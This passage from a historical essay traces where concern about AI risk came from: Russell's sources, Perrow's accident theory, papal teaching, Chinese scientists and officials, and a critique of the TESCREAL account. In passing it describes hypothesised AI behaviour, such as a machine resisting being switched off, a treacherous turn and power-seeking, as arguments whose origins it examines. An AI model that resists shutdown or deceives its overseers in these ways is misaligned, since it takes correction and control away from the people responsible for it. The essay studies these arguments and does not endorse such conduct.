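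Russell is not clearly independent, because he had met the founders' arguments before he was convinced. A LessWrong post, *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook*, has long extracts from the third edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook, which appeared around the end of 2009. They now gave three and a half pages to the danger that success in AI might end the human race. They quoted Good, mentioned Vinge and Moravec, and cited Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter and Omohundro's paper.

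The extracts also show that the professors were not simply copying. Their example of a badly chosen goal was a machine told to minimise human suffering, which kills everyone because people will always find a way to suffer. Their summary of Yudkowsky described the task as designing "checks and balances" for AI systems that change over time. A reader complained under the post that Yudkowsky had not proposed this, and concluded that the professors had either misread him or quietly disagreed. Yudkowsky and Bostrom both used the example of a machine that seizes the world's resources to solve the Riemann hypothesis, but the textbook traces it to an earlier suggestion by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research.

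Once he was convinced, Russell openly shared the credit. On the website Edge, he attributed the explanation of how misaligned values could lead to disaster to "Steve Omohundro, Nick Bostrom, and others". In March 2015 he told Natalie Wolchover of Quanta Magazine that the argument from value alignment was the most convincing, and illustrated it with Bostrom's paperclips. In slides on MIRI's website, Russell argued that a machine doesn't need a survival instinct to resist being switched off, because it is hard to fetch the coffee after you're dead. Omohundro had made the same argument using a chess robot.

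Other parts of Russell's case come from his own field and don't depend on a fast takeoff or a single winner. He argues that for decades AI researchers have built machines that pursue a fixed objective supplied by a person. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, he predicts that this "standard model" will become steadily less workable in the real world, because nobody can specify objectives completely and correctly. His remedy is a machine that is uncertain about what people want and therefore has a reason to ask, watch and accept correction. One way to build it is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers someone's goals from their behaviour. Russell proposed that method in 1998 for other purposes.

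Russell therefore came to the question on his own but took part of his answer from the network. His endorsement adds more than another from inside the network would, but less than one from a complete outsider. He counts more like an outsider on the danger of wrong objectives, because he knew that problem from his own research, and more like an insider on machines that resist being switched off.

Readers have often given Russell's views a lot of weight. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) called *Human Compatible* important as an "artifact" because it proved that top scientists now took AI safety seriously. Until then, a philosopher's book had filled that role. Judea Pearl, a distinguished computer scientist and a pioneer of the study of cause and effect, wrote that *Human Compatible* had made him "a convert", and contrasted Russell with "outside alarmists and futurists". Pearl had no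 obvious debt to LessWrong, but part of what converted him had come from Omohundro and Bostrom through Russell. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for their work on deep learning, both said in 2023 that the rapid progress of language models had alarmed them, though Bengio had already praised *Human Compatible* as essential reading.

### Accidents without a villain

Engineers have a separate reason to expect disasters from complicated technology, one that doesn't depend on a machine's goals. The sociologist Charles Perrow explained it in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. Perrow argued that a system that is both complex and tightly coupled will eventually have a serious accident, even if every operator is competent. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned for, and in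 a tightly coupled one, a failure spreads before anyone can step in. Extra safety devices may make things worse by adding more parts that can interact.

Automated share trading has both features. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by about 9% and recovered most of the loss in roughly half an hour. The swing happened as trading programs reacted to one another faster than people could follow, and it did not require any of them to resist human control.

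This line of thought passes all three tests. Perrow was writing about power stations, chemical plants and aircraft when Yudkowsky was a small child, and his sources were accident reports. His work strongly supports the founders' claim that builders may not be able to foresee a failure or stop it in time, which Wiener had also made about machines that act faster than people. It gives much less support to the rest of their case, because people normally survive accidents, investigate them and learn from them. An argument for extinction or permanent loss of control also needs a reason why the failure would not end, and the founders' reason was that an agent would resist attempts to stop it.

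The two traditions lead to different safety policies. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights with SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in 2024. The Blueprint follows ordinary safety science, where the goal is to keep risks below an acceptable level during a technology's normal use, and it counts discrimination among the harms. SB 1047 was mainly meant to prevent mass casualties and huge financial losses. Wang points out that a model could be safe by either standard and unsafe by the other. He traces the concern with existential risk back to Wiener and cybernetics, so a critic of the field also places its origins well before Yudkowsky.

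### What worries the Pope?

Religious teachers have also become concerned about AI, from a starting point even further from these writers. Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), draws on Catholic social teaching and is about protecting the human person in the age of AI. After his election he said he had chosen his name partly in honour of Leo XIII, whose encyclical *Rerum Novarum* (1891) dealt with the treatment of workers in the industrial revolution.

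Leo worries mostly about people handing over their responsibility, not about machines taking over. If an officer lets a program choose targets and then blames it for a bombed school, anyone who shares this worry will think something has already gone badly wrong, even if the program did exactly what its makers intended and would have stopped when told to. Solving the alignment problem would not remove this objection, and a perfectly obedient machine might even make it easier for people to stop thinking about their orders.

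The Pope's teaching therefore has its own reasons and sources. He agrees with the founders that humans should stay in charge, but his reasons would apply to much less powerful machines, so his teaching isn't evidence that he shares their fear of a takeover.

Catholic writers have picked up the fear of extinction too. In January 2025, under Pope Francis, two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et Nova*, a long note on artificial and human intelligence. *Antiqua et Nova* mentions the concern that autonomous weapons could threaten humanity's survival, and attributes it to AI researchers.

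## Where does concern in China and other non-English-speaking countries come from?

Chinese scientists read English, and a popular version of Bostrom's argument reached the Chinese public within a year of *Superintelligence*, so concern about AI in China may owe something to the founding network. Some people there may still have come to worry about AI on their own, because China has many of the world's AI researchers, its own philosophical traditions and a government that has long wanted technology to be "controllable".

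### A blog post on WeChat

In January 2015 Tim Urban published his *Wait But Why* post on superintelligence. A Chinese translation followed in February and spread widely on the messaging service WeChat. So many readers were asking whether humanity was finished that William Yang Wang, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, replied in the magazine of the China Computer Federation. In *奇点理论* ("Singularity Theory"), Wang (2015) told them there was no need to worry. He traced the idea of the singularity to Vinge and Kurzweil and did not mention Bostrom. He complained that the idea had no mathematics and no testable predictions, and that Kurzweil sold expensive health supplements to his fans.

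A Chinese edition of *Superintelligence* came out the same year, and one of Russell's *Human Compatible* in 2020. Famous outsiders such as the physicist Stephen Hawking also spread the concern. Hawking (2017) told a Beijing technology conference by video that powerful AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. He had written a newspaper article on the subject with Russell three years before. A Chinese think tank's white paper on AI security, excerpted in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), traces the concern from Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics in 1942 to Hawking and Elon Musk in 2017. Someone in China could easily have become worried about AI in these years without hearing of Yudkowsky.

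### Zhou, Huang and a reference list

In January 2018 Zhou Zhihua, a machine learning researcher at Nanjing University, published a two-page essay on strong AI (machines with general, human-like intelligence) in the same magazine. Zhou wrote that mainstream research was not heading towards strong AI and that researchers should leave it alone, because a machine with a mind of its own might not be willing to serve people. Huang Tiejun of Peking University replied in the next issue that humanity could not stay satisfied with weak AI and that nobody could halt the evolution of intelligence.

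Three years later Huang, his colleague Gao Wen and others set out the dangers at length in *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2021). The Chinese Academy of Engineering paid for the work under a project on secure and "independently controllable" AI. Fourteen of the paper's 23 references are to Chinese authors or agencies, including four to Huang's own writing.

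The paper's reference list has one book by Bostrom, *Superintelligence*, and nothing by Russell or Yudkowsky. The paper cites the book five times: once for the term itself, once for the treacherous turn, twice for ways to choose a machine's motives, and once for the difficulty of copying a brain in software. It also follows the book in places without citing it. It points out that a machine told to make people smile could do so by stimulating their muscles, a version of an example by Yudkowsky that Bostrom had reused. It concludes that if AI sets off an intelligence explosion, "the default result will inevitably be catastrophic", and that people should therefore design a controlled one. To show that OpenAI had studied safety problems, it cites a 2016 paper by Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt, Karnofsky's three technical advisers.

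Other parts of the paper come from engineering. A European rocket failed because its data needed more digits than the hardware could hold, and the authors blame a wrong assumption in trading software for the Wall Street flash crash. They expect general AI to bring similar failures, made worse because nobody can fully explain what a neural network is doing. They also expect a machine to become much harder to control once it is conscious, whereas Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on consciousness. But they write that Chinese academics and companies were paying too little attention to the security of general AI and lagged behind researchers abroad, so they seem to have seen themselves as joining a foreign discussion.

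### "The Bostrom of China?"

The Chinese philosopher Zhao Tingyang gives more distinctive reasons for concern. Ding, in *ChinAI Newsletter #14*, translated a long essay by Zhao on superintelligence and asked in the headline whether he was "The Bostrom of China". Zhao writes about the same subject as Bostrom, but his argument is less similar. In *How Could AI Develop Its Self-consciousness?*, Zhao (2019) argues that the danger comes from a machine's self-consciousness, not its abilities. He thinks a machine could do anything it liked if it could reflect on its own system, write itself new rules and invent a language as rich as ours. In his view, such a machine would be most dangerous if it learned human desires, emotions and values, because all hostility comes from them.

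Yudkowsky and Bostrom argued nearly the reverse. They thought a machine could be dangerous without being hostile, and their main remedy was to give it human values. If Zhao is right, doing so could make things worse. He and Bostrom agree that superintelligence is dangerous, but Zhao's reasons don't support Bostrom's. Zhao also wrote after the Chinese edition of *Superintelligence* came out, so the founders may have prompted him to consider the question, even though he reached his own conclusion.

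English-speaking readers mostly hear about Chinese concern from people connected to the founding network. Jeffrey Ding was working at FHI when he translated Zhao. Brian Tse, who founded the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, helped translate the Peking University paper while affiliated with the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began inside FHI. The longest recent collection of quotations may be MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI campaigns for a halt to AI development, so it has a reason to look for signs that China might join. The quotations are real, but quotations from worried experts can't show how common their view is.

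### A survey from before the dialogues

Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who works on brain-inspired AI, surveyed views on strong AI from May to July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. The survey, reported in *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023), received 1,032 valid responses, about 29% of them from AI scholars and developers. It found that 68% of respondents thought strong AI poses an existential risk to humanity, and 77% thought people should develop it. If everyone answered both questions, at least 45% must have held both views. Of the 63 experts with academic honours whom Zeng's team invited, 72% saw an existential risk.

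It is easy to read too much into these figures. The team posted the survey publicly and shared it on WeChat, so respondents may have been unusually interested in the subject. A yes-or-no question also doesn't separate people who put the risk at one in a thousand from people who expect to die of it. In their own words, respondents most often mentioned machines becoming uncontrollable, though many worried about unemployment and inequality. Some of the honoured experts feared that machines would compete with people for resources, which is close to the idea of instrumental convergence.

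Nobody asked the respondents where they got these ideas, which could have come from Bostrom, Hawking, films or their own thinking. The survey shows that the worry was common in at least some educated Chinese circles two years before Chinese scientists began signing international statements about it, so those statements can't have caused the worry.

### Yao, Zhang and the international dialogues

Zeng signed two of the main statements on AI risk in 2023, the call to pause giant AI experiments and the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence warning about extinction. MIRI records that he also told the UN Security Council that humans have not given superintelligence "any practical reasons why they should protect humankind".

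The most distinguished Chinese scientist to give such warnings is Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, the country's only Turing Award winner. At a Shanghai conference in 2024, he said that people had "suddenly found a way to create a new species" many times more powerful than themselves, and that this species would eliminate them if they did nothing. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) quotes the speech in its history of how these scientists gained influence. Yao's warning is the "second species" argument that Richard Ngo had found to be central to the Western case.

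Yao is also a main convener of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of private meetings that produce joint statements by Chinese and Western scientists. His fellow conveners were Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu who now works at Tsinghua. FAR AI, an American research group that had received Open Philanthropy grants, helped organise the October 2023 meeting near Oxford that produced the first statement. Concordia AI has convened safety discussions inside China, and its researcher Kwan Yee Ng helped write the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio led the report, and Zhang was a senior adviser.

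A statement from these dialogues therefore comes from people who have been discussing the subject together, so counting Yao, Russell and Bengio as three separate witnesses means counting some of the same reasoning three times. Yao's agreement is still a useful check, because he is an outstanding theorist who could have found flaws in the argument. It is less clear how much the contact changed anyone's mind. Singer and colleagues date worry among Chinese technical experts to the late 2010s at the latest. In one place they describe safety ideas spreading into China from abroad, and in another, ideas that developed in China joining an international movement. Both probably happened, and their interviews don't separate the two.

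### What the Chinese state means by control

Official concern predates the dialogues. CAICT's *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021), from a state research academy, starts from a Politburo meeting in October 2018 at which Xi Jinping called for AI to be safe, reliable and controllable. But Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies explains in DigiChina's *Forum* that "controllable" can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology. A call for controllable AI therefore need not reflect a fear that machines will resist their owners.

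| Date | Official text or event | Main worry |
|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | Xi at the Politburo: AI should be "controllable" | Security in a broad sense |
| 2021 | Science ministry's ethical norms: AI "always under human control" | Human control, as a general principle |
| July 2023 | Rules for generative AI | Politically sensitive content |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration, which China signed | Catastrophic harm, deliberate or accidental |
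| July 2024 | Communist Party plan for an AI safety supervision system | Public safety, with the risks left open |
| February 2025 | Launch document of China's safety association | Misuse, and "catastrophic or existential risks" |
| April 2025 | Politburo: "unprecedented risks and challenges" | Left open |
| July 2026 | Xi's speech in Shanghai | "Loss of control", in a disputed sense |
| November 2026 | Xi at the Shenzhen summit: AI "always under human control" | AI security risks in general |

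The phrase Xi used in November 2026 was thus at least five years old. It can't have come from the dialogues, because the 2021 norms came out two years before the first one. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar, chaired the body that published the norms and later signed two of the dialogues' statements.

Even so, some of the founding network's work reached the Chinese government before 2023. *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (Tan, 2018) is a lecture that the computer scientist Tan Tieniu gave to China's top legislators. Tan described an "angel" camp and a "devil" camp among people who discuss AI, and cited a February 2018 report by researchers at Oxford, Cambridge, OpenAI and elsewhere. FHI had helped lead that report, but the concern it brought to the legislators was about criminals and governments misusing AI, not about machines escaping control.

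The newest official language is closer to the founders' concern. Xi spoke of "loss of control" in Shanghai in July 2026, which Arcesati believes is his first known use of the phrase about AI in particular. She doubts that he meant what alignment researchers mean by it. An essay in the Party's main theory journal the day before treated keeping human judgement and power in an age of AI as part of human control, and people could lose both even to a perfectly obedient machine. State media have also used an argument much like the founders' "fragility of value". A February 2026 article in China Daily warned that if a superintelligence's goals differed even slightly from human values, its abilities could magnify the difference into a catastrophe.

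Chinese leaders also have reasons to talk about these risks whether or not they fear them. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group suggests in the same DigiChina forum that safety seemed a distant problem to Beijing while Chinese models lagged, but that a country near the frontier needs to address other countries' worries if it wants to lead. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in Paris in February 2025, fits this reading. Singer and colleagues found that it existed mainly to represent China abroad. Four months after the launch, it seemed to have no budget or staff of its own, and its website was only in English. The order of "safety" and "development" is reversed in its Chinese name.

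Some Chinese scholars treat talk of extinction as a foreign idea. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre, says the US emphasises "existential risks", which presents US technology companies as both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. China, by contrast, calls AI safety "a global public good". Yet the centre's head, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, is the safety association's main public champion, and the association's launch document also uses the word "existential". So there is no single Chinese position, even among people who work closely together.

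Diplomacy in late 2026 did little to clarify what the leaders mean when they talk about AI risk. In September the US and China agreed to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence" and set up a channel for reporting incidents (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi urged the two countries to address AI's security risks together, while Donald Trump opposed global rules (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that both men wanted humans always involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That concern, like the Pope's, is about human responsibility for killing.

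### France and India

France and India each announced a national counterpart to the AI safety institutes in January 2025. According to Singer and colleagues, neither announcement discussed whether advanced AI might be hard to control, although that fear had helped to motivate the first institutes in Britain and the United States. Both governments had already taken part in the international AI summits, so they had certainly heard the argument. Their announcements show that a country can set up such an institute without sharing the worry that inspired the first ones. But the omission is weak evidence of what French and Indian researchers think, because a government may leave a danger out of an announcement when it disagrees, wants investment or has more urgent problems.

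France also has an older tradition of its own. In 1954 the sociologist Jacques Ellul argued that technology had begun to develop by its own logic and that no one could direct it. He wrote this 11 years before Good's paper on the intelligence explosion, so he can't have taken it from the founding network. But he was describing how a whole society comes to serve its techniques. His argument, like Butler's, supports the slow version of losing control and gives no reason to expect a machine to seize power. India is a poor place to look for ideas that developed apart from English-language writing, because English is an official language there.

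### Which cases are separate?

None of the Chinese cases clearly passes all three tests of contact, reasons and ancestry. Zhou comes closest. His reason is short, doesn't depend on a fast takeoff or a goal-maximiser, and could occur to anyone who imagines a machine with a mind of its own. But he published it three years after Urban's post spread on WeChat, and two pages are too few to show whether the post influenced him.

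Huang and his colleagues should be treated much like Russell. They have their own expertise on unreliable hardware and unexplained neural networks, but they relied on Bostrom for the treacherous turn. Zhao makes a separate argument, but about a different danger. Yao and Zhang are best treated as participants in the same international discussion who are well qualified to check its arguments.

The Chinese state's wish for controllable technology has separate roots in Party rule and national security, but for most of its history it concerned dangers other than losing control of AI. By the time Xi spoke of that danger, scientists in regular contact with Russell and Bengio had been advising the government for years. Official statements were therefore independent of the founders at first, but became less so as they moved closer to the founders' concern.

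Experiments in Chinese laboratories may prove more useful than any of these endorsements. Concordia AI reports in its slides that Chinese researchers who test advanced models used to concentrate on bias, toxic language and political content, but now pay more attention to power-seeking and to chemical and biological misuse. The idea of testing for power-seeking goes back to Omohundro and Bostrom, but the test results won't depend on either writer.

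## Is the "TESCREAL" account, which ties AI risk concern to transhumanism and eugenics, good history?

Some critics trace AI risk concern back further than Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of AI, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, place it among seven related ideologies that they believe have roots in twentieth-century eugenics. They call these ideologies the TESCREAL bundle, after their initials.

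| Term | Meaning | Someone linked with it |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing | Julian Huxley |
| Extropianism | An early, libertarian form of transhumanism that hoped for endless progress | Max More |
| Singularitarianism | Machines will surpass human intelligence and transform the world | Ray Kurzweil |
| Cosmism | People will merge with technology and spread through the universe | Ben Goertzel |
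| Rationalism | The LessWrong community's effort to reason better | Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Effective altruism | Finding and funding the ways of doing the most good | William MacAskill |
| Longtermism | Improving the long-run future is a key moral priority | Nick Bostrom |

Torres has first-hand knowledge of these movements, but also a personal quarrel with former colleagues. In Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*, they describe promoting longtermism for about a decade before turning against it in 2019. They told Sirius (2023), in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, that they had also been a reluctant transhumanist, because they thought the technology was inevitable and wanted to help steer it.

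### The First Monday paper

Gebru and Torres published their full argument in the journal First Monday in April 2024. Jaiswal (2025), who summarized it for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, writes that they drew on the writings of leading figures, journalists' reports about projects and money, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. Gebru and Torres divide eugenics into two waves. The first began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century and tried to control who had children. The second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it seem possible to "improve" people within one generation.

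They treat the bundle as an example of the second wave. They say its movements have common origins and overlapping members, and that these movements promise utopia and warn of apocalypse. They also say the movements share discriminatory attitudes, including a preoccupation with IQ, and have great influence among technology billionaires.

In their paper, Gebru and Torres mainly try to explain what AI companies do now. They ask why companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any intellectual task, when nobody can design proper tests for a machine with no defined purpose. They blame this pursuit for environmental damage, poorly documented training data and the exploitation of workers. They also argue that talk of extinction helps companies avoid responsibility for those harms. They accept that many people working on AGI do not hold the seven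 ideologies.

The argument contains at least five historical claims, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

| Claim | How well the evidence supports it |
|---|---|
| The same people moved between the movements | Well for the leaders; nobody has counted the rest |
| The movements' ideas descend from one another | Partly, but effective altruism also has separate origins |
| The line runs back to eugenics | Partly for human enhancement, hardly at all for the dangers of AI |
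| The bundle drives the race to build AGI | It helped to start the race, but probably isn't needed to keep it going |
| The bundle explains why researchers fear AI | Poorly, especially outside the founding network |

### A mailing list of about 100 people

The best evidence for overlapping membership is the extropians mailing list, which Bostrom, Hanson and Yudkowsky all used. According to Ben Goertzel's *The Extropian Creed*, Max More and a friend, T. O. Morrow, printed 50 copies of the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988, and the list followed in 1991. The writer Jules Evans, quoted in Roughly Daily, puts the membership at only about 100 and includes Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Moravec and Drexler. Yudkowsky later founded LessWrong and Bostrom became a leading longtermist, so these two men alone connect most of the seven movements in the acronym.

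But people left the list with very different interests. Evans also names Julian Assange, who founded WikiLeaks, and the cryptocurrency pioneers Hal Finney and Nick Szabo, whose best-known work was not about the dangers of AI.

Torres also sets a low bar for membership. Torres's 2023 Truthdig article, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, counts anyone linked to more than one of the seven ideologies as a "TESCREAList". That definition covers 120 different combinations of the ideologies. Someone linked only to extropianism and cosmism would qualify, and so would someone linked only to effective altruism and longtermism, although these two people would have no ideology in common.

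The TESCREAL label can mislead about what a person believes. David Wood, a British futurist and former smartphone executive, calls himself a transhumanist and a singularitarian in Mindplex Magazine's *Against Contractionism*, so he meets Torres's definition. But he rejects longtermism and says he wants to help people alive today. He compares the label to treating every atheist as a murderer because of Stalin and Mao.

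Wood was responding to the interview with Sirius, in which Torres had already agreed that transhumanists vary a great deal. Torres said the term was meant to capture the movements' techno-utopian vision and point to its worst aspects, which Torres thought had become the most influential. That is a fair defence of applying the label to powerful people, but it doesn't justify assuming that a transhumanist like Wood, or a student in an effective altruism group, holds the other views it covers.

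### One family tree or several?

Torres compares the TESCREAL movements to suburban sprawl, in which each new town grows out of the last until nobody can see the borders. The comparison fits the earlier movements quite well. Extropianism was the first organised form of modern transhumanism, and Yudkowsky started out in those circles before he turned from trying to hasten AI to warning about it.

Historians have described the same shift from optimism to alarm. Apolline Taillandier's essay *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat* covers utopian visions of life after humanity and later warnings of catastrophe. Gleiberman, a doctoral student at Antwerp, argues in a working paper that effective altruists turned transhumanist optimism into a focus on preventing disasters, while still supporting the development of the same technologies.

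The account is weaker on where effective altruism came from. Truthdig describes the movement as what happens when rationalists turn to ethics. That leaves out Peter Singer's moral philosophy and the charity evaluator GiveWell, whose co-founder Karnofsky was still advising donors against giving to MIRI in 2012. Rationalists and effective altruists did mix, and Open Philanthropy's money later helped join them, but the two movements had separate origins.

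Transhumanists disagreed among themselves about how the future would arrive. Taillandier's *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales* (2021) takes its title from an essay that Yudkowsky wrote as a teenager. She identifies three transhumanist pictures of the future, each with a different idea of what moves history: the Promethean (the unlimited freedom of individuals who remake themselves), the spontaneous (the workings of the market) and the scalar (the adding up of everyone's interests over the long term). She places all three within postwar liberalism but finds their ideas partly in conflict. A libertarian who trusts the market and a longtermist who wants to add up everyone's welfare may both hope for a posthuman future, but they would govern it very differently.

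James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a neuroscientist, object that Gebru and Torres left out part of the history. In their 2023 essay *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, they argue that each of these philosophies has a progressive wing, and that condemning them all discourages the left from thinking about the future. They made the same case in 2025 on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?*

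Torres told Sirius that Hughes had been "somewhat influential" but much less so than Bostrom. That is a good answer to who has power in Silicon Valley but a poor one to where the ideas came from, because leaving out less successful thinkers makes the history look like a single line of descent. But Hughes and Sennesh go too far when they call the account a conspiracy theory. Most of it concerns published writings, public conferences and known donations, and it does not require a secret plot.

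### From Julian Huxley to Nick Bostrom

The main link to eugenics is the British biologist Julian Huxley, a leading eugenicist who gave transhumanism its name. In a 1957 essay, which *Julian Huxley and Transhumanism* reproduces, he wrote "I believe in transhumanism" and hoped that humanity would reach a new kind of existence. He was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962.

It is less clear that he gave the modern movement its ideas. In Metanexus' *H+: True Transhumanism*, Max More says that he coined the modern sense of the word "independently". More has an obvious reason to prefer that version, but two people could easily have come up with the word separately. Bohan notes that More has also credited Nietzsche as a formative influence.

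Huxley and More could share an intellectual background even if More had never read Huxley. In *Cosmos-Politanism*, Bell and Taillandier begin their history of transhumanism with the First World War. They connect its early visions of the future to Darwin, and especially to the way biologists combined natural selection with Mendel's genetics. Eugenicists relied on the same science. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology, transhumanists often prefer to claim humanism and the Enlightenment as their heritage. Both lines of descent can be real, but critics and transhumanists have each tended to emphasise the one that suits them.

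Bostrom's early writing provides more direct evidence. Truthdig quotes his 2002 paper on existential risks, which considered whether less intelligent people might have more children until humanity evolved into "a less brainy but more fertile species". This worry resembles Galton's. But Bostrom added that IQ scores had been rising, and that evolution was probably too slow for the effect to matter before other developments overtook it. He also expected genetic engineering to let parents choose more intelligent children. *Superintelligence* later discussed selecting embryos for intelligence as one way to produce more capable minds.

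Torres also found an email Bostrom sent to the extropians mailing list in the 1990s, claiming that Black people were less intelligent than white people. Bostrom apologised in 2023 and said he repudiated the email. Torres replies that Bostrom apologised for a racial slur but did not withdraw the claim about intelligence. The email is good evidence that a founder of the field once expressed a racist belief that first-wave eugenicists also held, but it is not evidence that his later arguments about AI depend on that belief.

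Part of the dispute is about what "eugenics" means. Letting parents choose embryos for intelligence, as transhumanists propose, is eugenics if the word means trying to improve the traits people inherit, but not if it means governments deciding who may have children. Torres uses the broad meaning and calls transhumanism "liberal eugenics", but told Sirius that changing inherited genes to prevent terrible diseases could be permissible in some cases. Torres mainly fears that this would lead to "enhancement", with people like Bostrom deciding what counts as better.

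The eugenic line is mostly about improving human beings, and none of the six founding premises about AI requires that. Instrumental convergence, for example, doesn't depend on whether intelligence is inherited or whether some people are worth more than others. The closest connection is the habit of treating intelligence as a single quantity that can be raised without limit, as Bostrom did in his formula for takeoff, but his definition of intelligence doesn't depend on IQ tests. Butler and Wiener had also worried about machines escaping control without drawing on any of the seven movements.

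### What started the race to AGI?

Gebru and Torres have good evidence that the TESCREAL movements helped some AI companies get started. Torres told Sirius that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis attended transhumanist conferences, and that his co-founder Shane Legg spoke at the Singularity Summit and received money from a Canadian branch of the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to their first investor, and Jaan Tallinn was an early investor. Goertzel, a former extropian, gave "artificial general intelligence" its name.

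The dates help show which of the seven ideologies could have mattered. Truthdig says longtermists were partly responsible for founding both DeepMind and OpenAI, but also dates longtermism's emergence from effective altruism to the early 2010s. DeepMind's founders started the company in 2010, too early for that movement to have inspired them, though Bostrom's earlier writing about the far future could have. Singularitarianism is a much more likely influence. The wish to build a machine with human-level intelligence is older than the whole bundle; John McCarthy and other founders of AI research had it in 1955.

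In *The AGI Mythology*, the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, offers a more commercial explanation. It says most developers had abandoned the older ambition, and interest revived in the 2010s when companies such as OpenAI took up the term "AGI", which later became central to their marketing. Torres agrees that Microsoft and Google expect to make money, but calls the ideology "no less integral" to the explanation.

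These explanations can both be right about different stages. A company may need believers to start it when most experts think its goal is absurd. Once it has a popular product, investors have a reason to pay for a better one whatever they think about colonising space. The race would probably continue even if everyone now working on AGI gave up the seven ideologies, because rivals could still earn a great deal from more capable systems, and companies in China with no known connection to the extropians are building them too.

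Money is also a poor measure of ideological influence here. Jaiswal reports the paper's claim that current and former billionaires have put tens of billions of dollars into the TESCREAL bundle. Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants totaled only about $330 million by 2023, so most of the larger sum must have gone elsewhere. If that sum includes investments in AI companies, many of the investors also wanted a profit.

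In 2023 Sirius asked Torres whether the owners and programmers in Silicon Valley boardrooms believed in TESCREAL ideas. Torres had a "strong suspicion" that many would not call themselves transhumanists but would support merging AI with the brain and settling space. A survey of founders and investors could test this, particularly if it asked what they believed before they stood to gain from AI.

### Why do some of them fear AI and others not?

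By Torres's own account, the bundle includes both people who expect AI to kill everyone and people who want to build it as fast as possible. Yudkowsky is the best-known member of the first group. The investor Marc Andreessen, in the second, once called himself a "TESCREAList" on Twitter. If members of both camps are equally likely to hold the shared worldview, the fact that someone holds it is no evidence of which camp they are in.

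A shared worldview may still explain why Yudkowsky and Andreessen are arguing about AI doom at all. Ozy Brennan, a blogger in the rationalist community, grants this in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* while criticising most of the TESCREAL account. Brennan makes the comparison with American politics, where a medieval peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats agree about voting and free speech. Yudkowsky and Andreessen likewise agree that human minds are not unique and that AI will be among the most important technologies in history. Many outsiders would dispute those assumptions before they got to the question of doom. Brennan complains that Torres treats people who share such premises as if they also accepted every other belief in the bundle.

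Fear of AI was in some ways a break with the TESCREAL bundle's past. Jules Evans writes in Philosophy for Life's *How did transhumanism become the religion of the super-rich?* that the extropians' "greatest enemy" was the US Food and Drug Administration, which they accused of "safety fascism". Transhumanism alone does not explain how people went from that view to asking governments to halt AI development. Yudkowsky changed his mind because of an argument about machines' goals, which someone can accept or reject without wanting to live forever.

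Torres attributes much of the alarm to longtermism, because extinction would also prevent trillions of future people from being born. But the number of future people affects how bad extinction would be, not how likely AI is to cause it. The risk is frightening even without counting them, since a 5% chance of killing all eight billion people alive today equals 400 million deaths on average. Brennan adds that people who worry about AI generally expect it soon, and do not rearrange their lives over a one-in-a-billion chance. This is mostly right, though longtermism can explain why some donors funded work on AI risk instead of malaria when they thought the chance of disaster was small.

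The history of ideas about extinction supports the same conclusion. The historian Thomas Moynihan's *X-Risk* (2020) traces them back to the Enlightenment, long before the seven movements. Torres, who has also written a history of the subject, told Sirius that earlier writers had discussed both extinction and the future it would destroy. In Torres's view, the loss of that future became the main focus in the 2000s. This plausibly explains what longtermism added, but it doesn't explain the fear of extinction itself.

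The account also becomes hard to test if anyone who fears AI counts as part of the bundle. In May 2023, People of Color in Tech (2023) reported a tweet in which Gebru said that Yoshua Bengio had decided to "FULLY align himself" with it. Her evidence was that he had written about "rogue AI" and cited people such as Bostrom. A citation shows influence, but Bengio could accept one of Bostrom's arguments without accepting transhumanism, just as Russell could. If citing Bostrom makes someone a member, the claim that the bundle explains fear of AI becomes true by definition for most people who write about AI risk. The surveys suggest that many other AI researchers are worried without knowing much of the founders' vocabulary.

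### How newer research uses the account

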